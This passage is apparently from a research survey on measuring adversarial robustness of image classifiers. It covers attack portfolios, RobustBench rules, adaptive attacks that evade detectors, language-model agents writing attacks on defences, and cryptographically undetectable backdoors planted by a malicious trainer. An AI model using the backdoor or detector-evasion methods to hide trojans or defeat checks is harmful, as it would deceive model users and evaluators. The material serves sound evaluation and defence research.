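Other problems were bugs and inefficiencies in the code. One library's DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and the original code of another attack crashed unless every image in the batch was misclassified at the start. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack computed the gradients of two logits separately and subtracted them, although a single backward pass on the difference gives the same result. The extra backward pass leaves the attack with fewer steps under a fixed budget.

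Attacks that use about the same number of passes can differ widely in computing time. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the slowest Carlini–Wagner version took 2,314 seconds for 1,961 passes, while PDPGD, another gradient-based attack, took 285 seconds for 1,984.

### Thirty models and three budgets

Scionis and colleagues combine the optimality measure with greedy selection. Their pool contains seven attacks that search for the smallest change that succeeds, with options for random restarts and for targeting particular wrong classes. They ran each attack for up to 1,000 queries, counting both forward and backward passes, and recorded its progress every ten queries. The greedy search could then look up the result of a shorter run without repeating the attack.

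The portfolios were built on 17 models and tested on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. At each stage, the search adds the queries that most improve average optimality per query. It produces portfolios of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for each of four norms, and each larger portfolio extends the smaller one. The search is described as a heuristic, and no guarantee is claimed for it.

Average optimality on the held-out models was within 0.4 points of that on the training models. Tripling the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised average optimality by 1.12 points under ℓ1, 0.73 under ℓ2 and only 0.28 under ℓ∞. For these attacks and models, most of the improvement under ℓ∞ therefore came in the first 4,000 queries.

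Scionis and colleagues report that their largest portfolio "matched or exceeded" AutoAttack in 62 of 90 comparisons at the standard values of ε, but that total includes ties. Counting ties separately gives this table, in which a lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Norm | Portfolio left lower accuracy | Equal | AutoAttack left lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 16 models | 4 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 21 models | 8 | 1 |
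| ℓ∞ | 5 models | 8 | 17 |

The portfolio clearly beats AutoAttack under ℓ2, with its largest gains on ImageNet. Under ℓ∞, the most common setting, AutoAttack usually wins, though never by more than 0.9 points, and it uses fewer queries, at most about 6,700 per image on average. AutoAttack may do better there partly because it uses much of its computation for targeted runs, while the greedy search gave them only 100 of its 12,000 queries under ℓ∞. But AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, so the portfolio saves computation for anyone who needs several values, because it gives the whole curve in one evaluation.

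On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, AutoAttack gave a slight advantage to models trained for a different norm. AutoAttack and the portfolio agreed within 0.1 points on the four models trained only against ℓ2 changes. For 11 of the 12 trained only against ℓ∞ changes, the portfolio lowered accuracy by a further 0.1 to 1.5 points, and the twelfth was already at zero. For example, AutoAttack puts an ℓ∞-trained model by Cui and colleagues 0.6 points ahead of an ℓ2-trained one by Engstrom and colleagues, while the portfolio puts it 0.3 points behind, though both gaps are only a few images in 1,000.

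All seven attacks in the pool use gradients, so the portfolios can't fairly test models that mask them, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAE's pool has the same gap. Adding Square Attack might not fix this, because greedy selection keeps only the attacks that help on the training models. Square Attack adds almost nothing on ordinary adversarially trained models, so the search would probably leave it out, and the portfolio would then fail on a model like Xiao's. Either the training set needs some models with masked gradients, or part of the budget has to go to a search-based attack regardless of what the greedy search selects.

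### Rankings without a single ε

Because the order of models changes with ε, Scionis and colleagues also rank them by the area under the whole curve. They divide each model's area by that of an imaginary model that does as well on every image as the best real model does. The table gives the resulting ranks of six of the 20 CIFAR-10 models:

| Model and the norm used in its training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
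|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Jiang, ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong, ℓ0 (TRADES version) | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Maini, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Rade, ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Rade, ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

Both Rade models are ResNet-18s from the same group, so most of the difference between them probably comes from training. On ImageNet the ranks change less, and the three models by Singh and colleagues stay in the top four under every norm.

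Ranking by area avoids choosing one ε, but it gives equal weight to every ε up to the point where the imaginary model fails, including changes much larger than many users care about. The ImageNet Swin trained with a gradient penalty is much more accurate than the WideResNet at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, yet their area scores are nearly equal, at 75.0% and 74.1%. The XCiT is slightly more accurate than the WideResNet at 4/255, but its area score is eight points lower. If the application limits the size of changes, accuracy at that limit is more informative than the area.

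### Can a weak candidate be rejected early?

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries. Suppose an established model A has faced the full 12,000 queries, and a new candidate B faces the first 4,000. They argue that if B's curve already lies below A's, further queries can't reverse the outcome, so B can be rejected.

A's curve is also an upper bound, so although further attacks on B can only lower B's curve, a new attack on A could lower A's curve below B's. For example, if Zhang and Xu's model had been tested only with Auto-PGD using cross-entropy, the rule would reject the model from Mądry's group after a test with Square Attack, even though that model ranks higher under the full AutoAttack.

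The conclusion from their own example is much safer. At ε = 8/255, the candidate by Maini and colleagues had 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries, and the reference by Gowal and colleagues had 66.7% after 12,000. The order would reverse only if an undiscovered attack lowered the reference's accuracy by more than 30 points. The reference still had 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a search-based attack, so an error that large is unlikely.

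Rejecting a candidate early is a sensible way to save time when the gap is large and the reference has faced several kinds of attack. Unless a certificate establishes the ranking, the queries saved on the candidate are best used to run a different kind of attack on the reference.

### What a comparison should report

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies three recurring faults in tests of attacks: mismatched models and measures, unchecked implementations, and unequal computing budgets. These faults can also distort comparisons of defences.

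A fair report gives the worst case over all the attacks as the main score, and also lists the results for each attack separately because they can reveal gradient masking. If the outcome for each image is published, others can add a new attack and recalculate the worst case. Readers need to know the library and version used for each attack, along with its loss, step size and number of restarts, since the Auto-PGD results show how much these can matter.

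A comparison should use the same images, norm and ε for every model. Moving from 5,000 ImageNet test images to all 50,000 changed the AutoAE scores of five models by 0.15 to 0.45 points. That is more than AutoAE's improvement over AutoAttack on most of the 45 defences.

Budgets should list forward and backward passes separately, along with computing time and any passes used for tuning. But giving every model the same number of passes can be unfair. Each gradient in PGD takes one forward and one backward pass, so 2,000 passes allow 1,000 steps against an ordinary network. If PGD has to average 20 gradients per step against a randomised network, the same budget allows only 50 steps. The randomised model may then look more robust because the attack stopped too soon.

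Evaluators can run the same set of attacks on every model, then add attacks suited to each, such as averaged gradients for a randomized model or transfer from the bare classifier for a model with a front end. A plot of worst-case accuracy against the number of passes through the model would show whether the budget was large enough. If one model's accuracy has levelled off while another's is still falling, the second needs more passes before anyone ranks them.

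## What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

When a model's accuracy levels off under every attack in a portfolio, either few adversarial images remain to be found or all the attacks miss the same ones. Running the same attacks for longer can't distinguish the two cases. Passing the portfolio is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a model that passes may still fail under an adaptive attack, which someone designs for that model after studying how it works.

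### Thirteen defences and no common attack

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, the share of researchers who tried adaptive attacks on the defences they proposed rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The four researchers picked thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences and attacked them again. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to the level of a model without the defence. Twelve of the thirteen groups that had proposed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

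The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they didn't pick the failures afterwards.

The attacks all used known techniques, and the hard part was working out which one suited each defence. The researchers list six recurring themes, such as attacking the complete defence instead of a part of it, or replacing a loss function that doesn't track the attack's success. The first theme applied to seven of the thirteen defences, and no other applied to more than six. The researchers conclude that no single strategy would have been enough and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Two of their cases show why a strategy for one defence doesn't carry over to the next.

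### A network with a misleading slope

The first case is k-winners-take-all, an activation function by Xiao and colleagues that makes a network's output discontinuous. Tramèr and his co-authors attacked two ResNet-18s that use it, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues had claimed accuracy under attack of 13.1% for the network with ordinary training and 50.0% for the one with adversarial training.

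The first attack was PGD, run for 400 steps where the defense's designers had used 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. Each gradient described the loss only on the flat stretch between two jumps.

A staircase has the same problem. If each step is 1 cm deep and 1 cm high, the slope is zero almost everywhere, yet two points a metre apart differ in height by a metre. Measuring over a longer distance recovers the overall slope. The researchers reasoned that an attack could do the same with the loss. They estimated its average slope around each picture from 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 attack steps using these estimates, accuracy was 0% on the network with ordinary training and 0.16% on the other.

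A full run uses two million random changes per image, 400 times AutoAttack's query limit for Square Attack. The result also means the new activation function removed the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

### A detector that catches ordinary attacks

*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence by Roth and colleagues, adds a detector to a classifier. It assumes that random noise disturbs adversarial images more than unaltered ones. Let y be the class the model predicts and i any other class. The detector computes

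$$\bar\Delta_i = \left(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\right) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

where δ is random noise. This is the part of the predicted class's lead over class i that disappears when noise is added. If it exceeds a threshold for any class, the detector rejects the picture.

The following numbers are invented, with a threshold of 3:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost | Detector |
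|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepts |
| Altered by PGD | 40 | 15 | 25 | Rejects |
| Altered by Carlini–Wagner | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Rejects |
| Altered to imitate another picture | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepts |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and the detector catches its images because the model becomes abnormally confident in the wrong class. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that changes the label, so its images lie just across the decision boundary. The detector catches them because noise easily pushes them back. Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, which makes the wrong label more stable but leaves its lead over the other classes abnormally large.

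An attack that evades the detector has to produce an ordinary lead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* does this by choosing an unaltered picture x_t from another class and using PGD to minimise

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

so that the altered picture gets nearly the same logits as the unaltered one. The defence's designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the researchers also averaged the new loss over noisy copies, it caught none, although it still rejects some unaltered pictures.

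The attack on k-winners-take-all measured the slope of the usual cross-entropy loss in a different way. The attack on the detector used PGD's ordinary gradient with a new loss that imitates logits. Swapping the attacks would probably fail, because maximising cross-entropy produces the overconfident images that the detector catches, and imitating logits with PGD would follow the misleading gradients of k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack's losses don't account for a detector's threshold either. Tramèr and his co-authors expect imitating logits to fail even against a detector if the classifier behind it is adversarially trained.

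### An overestimate visible without a new attack

Some published scores are plainly impossible. Another of the thirteen defences trains several networks on different two-way tasks and combines their answers with an error-correcting code. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, and took the fall in accuracy up to that limit as evidence against gradient masking.

At a limit of 0.5, however, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic model gives that grey picture a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The original attacks had therefore overestimated the model's robust accuracy by almost 30 points.

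The cause was a chain of logarithms and exponentials after the networks, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The researchers removed these steps and switched to a margin loss. Using nine targeted runs, each restarted five times, they lowered accuracy at ε = 0.031 from a reported 57% to under 5%. The loss, targets and restarts are standard parts of a portfolio, but someone had to read the code to know which steps to remove.

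### RobustBench restricts the models instead

If every defence needs its own attack, comparing many of them becomes difficult. RobustML, an earlier website, ran no standard attack and relied on outside researchers to submit evaluations, which they seldom did. *RobustBench* keeps a fixed test and limits which models may enter:

- The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the picture. This excludes models that round their input, such as those with thermometer encoding.
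- It must always give the same answer to the same picture. This excludes every randomised defence, including the random choice among networks with denoising front ends that scored above 90% under AutoAttack.
- It can't run an optimisation loop while classifying. This excludes defences that adjust each picture or the network's weights at test time.

Designers must also have a public paper and share the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. Entries without weights are temporary, and the leaderboard marks them as unverified.

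These rules make the scores more comparable, but they also exclude some methods that may work. The maintainers acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help certify it, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. They chose dependable scores over accepting every defence, so the top-ranked model is the best only among those that standard attacks can test well. RobustBench does accept models designed for provable robustness if they follow the same rules.

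A model can satisfy all three rules and still get an inaccurate score. For one such model, by Xiao and colleagues, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 11 points. The maintainers added a warning after that case, but it depends on Square Attack succeeding, so it can't reveal a weakness that all four attacks miss. Outside evaluations can reveal such a weakness, but only if someone studies the model.

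### The leaderboards in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 186 robust models on RobustBench's four main leaderboards:

| Data and threat model | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

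The top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at ε = 8/255, by Amini and colleagues, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The WideResNet that led an earlier version of the leaderboard had 73.71%, and the leader in 2021 had 66.56%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so later models may have scored higher.

Bunzel's main point is that robust accuracy doesn't measure how much accuracy on unaltered pictures a model loses through adversarial training. The model by Amini and colleagues labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, 5.9 points fewer than the best classifier without adversarial training. Part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures. Where Bunzel could find the accuracy of the same architecture without adversarial training, the average gap was 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and 8.5 points for ImageNet models. Two models with equal robust accuracy under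 a portfolio of attacks can differ in their accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a comparison needs both numbers.

### Can programs design adaptive attacks?

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* soon provided a partial counterexample to the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Its program builds attacks from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger. Some tailoring can evidently be automated, at least if the program already has the parts it needs.

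Language models offer a more general approach, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this on 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 come from the code published with research papers or from other people's versions of it, and 24 come from a course whose teachers had rewritten defences to make them easy to analyse.

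The language model runs as an agent that can write programs, run them and respond to the results. It gets the defence's code, a working version of the vision model, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change each picture. The limit, measured in ℓ∞, is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The benchmark doesn't limit time or computation. An attack counts as successful if it lowers the vision model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

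The final conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives these success rates for two of Anthropic's language models and for the best combination of agents:

| Agent | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models perform almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 succeeds more than twice as often on research code. Results on simplified defences therefore poorly predict how an agent would perform on published ones.

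In an earlier version of the study, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then the best agent on research code, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained a usable derivative for 22. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its iterative attack on 11, so 29 of the 40 failures came before any attack began. No agent succeeded on any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Some failures did occur in the attack itself. When a defence's gradients were misleading, the agent never found a way around the problem, whereas human experts had found one for k-winners-take-all.

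The success criterion makes these rates hard to compare with robust accuracy. The model by Amini and colleagues would count as broken only if its accuracy fell below 46.8%, which no agent could achieve if its true robust accuracy is higher. An agent can therefore fail because a defence is robust, and even a successful attack may leave the model's robust accuracy heavily overestimated. Carlini and colleagues add that some of the implementations are simplified or have poorly chosen settings, so breaking one doesn't refute the original paper.

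Some of the defences had also been broken in earlier publications, which may have been in the agents' training data. This probably didn't help the agents much, because giving them the published attack paper made no significant difference.

The 37% figure shows that some adaptive attacks can be automated. It comes from language models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have discovered attack algorithms that advance the state of the art against language models, though it doesn't test the agents on image defences. These results don't justify relying on a fixed portfolio, because the agents write a different attack for each defence. They could reduce the expert time that adaptive testing needs, but an agent's failure to break a model is as inconclusive as any other failed attack.

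### Why no efficient attack can always succeed

Some limits would remain no matter how good the attacks became. *RobustBench* notes that computing robust accuracy exactly under ℓp constraints is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks with ReLU activations is NP-hard.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose that a, b and c can each be 0 or 1, and one condition of the puzzle is "a or b or not c". With a ReLU unit, which turns negative inputs into 0, the network can compute

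$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\left(1 - (a + b + (1 - c))\right)$$

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, for instance, the sum in the inner brackets is 0 and so is the result. One such expression represents each condition, and extra units rule out values between 0 and 1. If the network gives the wrong label only when every condition holds, an adversarial input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

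An attack that always found an adversarial image when one existed would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind. No known method does so in time polynomial in the puzzle's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If it is true, every deterministic portfolio with a polynomial running time misses an adversarial image on some network. A similar conclusion holds for randomised attacks under a slightly stronger assumption.

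The theorem does not show how often this happens. The network that defeats a portfolio may be unlike any that people would train, and a different portfolio may succeed on it. The theorem also does not rule out an exact answer for a particular network. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once their states are fixed the network is linear and easy to check. With 10 uncertain units there are at most 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With 300 there are up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to rule out large groups of combinations at once and may not finish in a reasonable time.

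### A model that looks robust to every efficient attacker

A result from cryptography is more troubling in one respect, because it concerns a single model that withstands every efficient attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can add a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer to specially prepared inputs. One of the paper's constructions uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one.

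In a simplified version for CIFAR-10, changing a colour value by one step out of 255 can store one binary digit, so a 512-digit signature fits into 512 of a picture's 3,072 values. The rest of the picture serves as the message. The backdoored model first checks whether the signature is valid for that message. If it is, the model returns a wrong label. Otherwise, it returns the original model's label.

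The trainer can sign any picture by changing each colour value by at most 1/255, so every picture has an adversarial version well within the usual limit of 8/255. If only one signature were valid, a random guess would succeed about once in 10¹⁵⁴ attempts. Gradients don't help an attacker find a signature either, because the model contains only the public key, and a secure scheme prevents people who know that key from forging signatures.

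Suppose the original model scores 70% under a portfolio. The backdoored copy also scores 70%, but its true robust accuracy is 0%. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient attack, including those not yet invented, can expose this by finding a signed picture. The NP-hardness result allows a different network to defeat each portfolio, but the backdoored copy defeats them all on every picture that the original model labels correctly under attack.

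Someone who examined this model's code might still notice that it checks signatures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* also describes backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect, even with the architecture, the weights and the training data. This stronger result applies to particular learning methods based on random features, where the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The paper doesn't extend it to every kind of vision model, and neither result is evidence that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. Both results matter most to someone who receives a model from a trainer they don't trust.

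Robust accuracy, as defined by a threat model, counts every adversarial image that exists, whether or not anyone can find it. A backdoored model is therefore not robust by this definition, even if only the holder of the key can exploit it. Calling it robust for practical purposes is reasonable if the threat is an outsider with limited computation. A sound verifier could not certify the model on any picture, because no valid proof could exist. This failure wouldn't reveal the backdoor, since verifiers often fail to certify ordinary models too.

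A model with an undetectable backdoor may still be repairable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them first. However, the repair changes the model, so its robustness would need to be tested again.

### When a proof settles the matter

For some models, a proof and a portfolio of attacks together settle whether the model is robust on almost every test picture. The clearest example is an MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues (2020), which Croce and Hein re-tested at ε = 0.3. The model is proven robust on 93.32% of the 10,000 test pictures and classifies 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack's four attacks, so only 64 pictures have an unknown status.

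Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone gave a robust accuracy of 95.32%, which would have left 200 pictures undecided. The other three attacks found adversarial images for 136 of them. The proof also limits how much each score can overestimate robust accuracy. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy overestimated it by at least 1.36 points and at most 2.00, while the overestimate from all four attacks together is at most 0.64 points. No future attack can change these upper limits, even one designed for this model.

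A certificate can limit how much accuracy under attack overestimates robustness, but only for the model it covers. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and the best accuracy under attack normally belong to different models, so the difference between them doesn't limit the overestimate for either model. The useful comparison is between a single model's certified accuracy and its own accuracy under attack.

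*RobustBench* doesn't list that gap, because its maintainers measure only upper bounds. They explain that certified accuracy is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models that weren't trained to be certified. The leaderboard score for the model by Amini and colleagues therefore shows only that its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 75.28%. The long record of attacks on similar models makes a figure near 75.28% far more plausible than one near 0%, but this is a judgement from experience, and the ImageNet scores depend on the same judgement.
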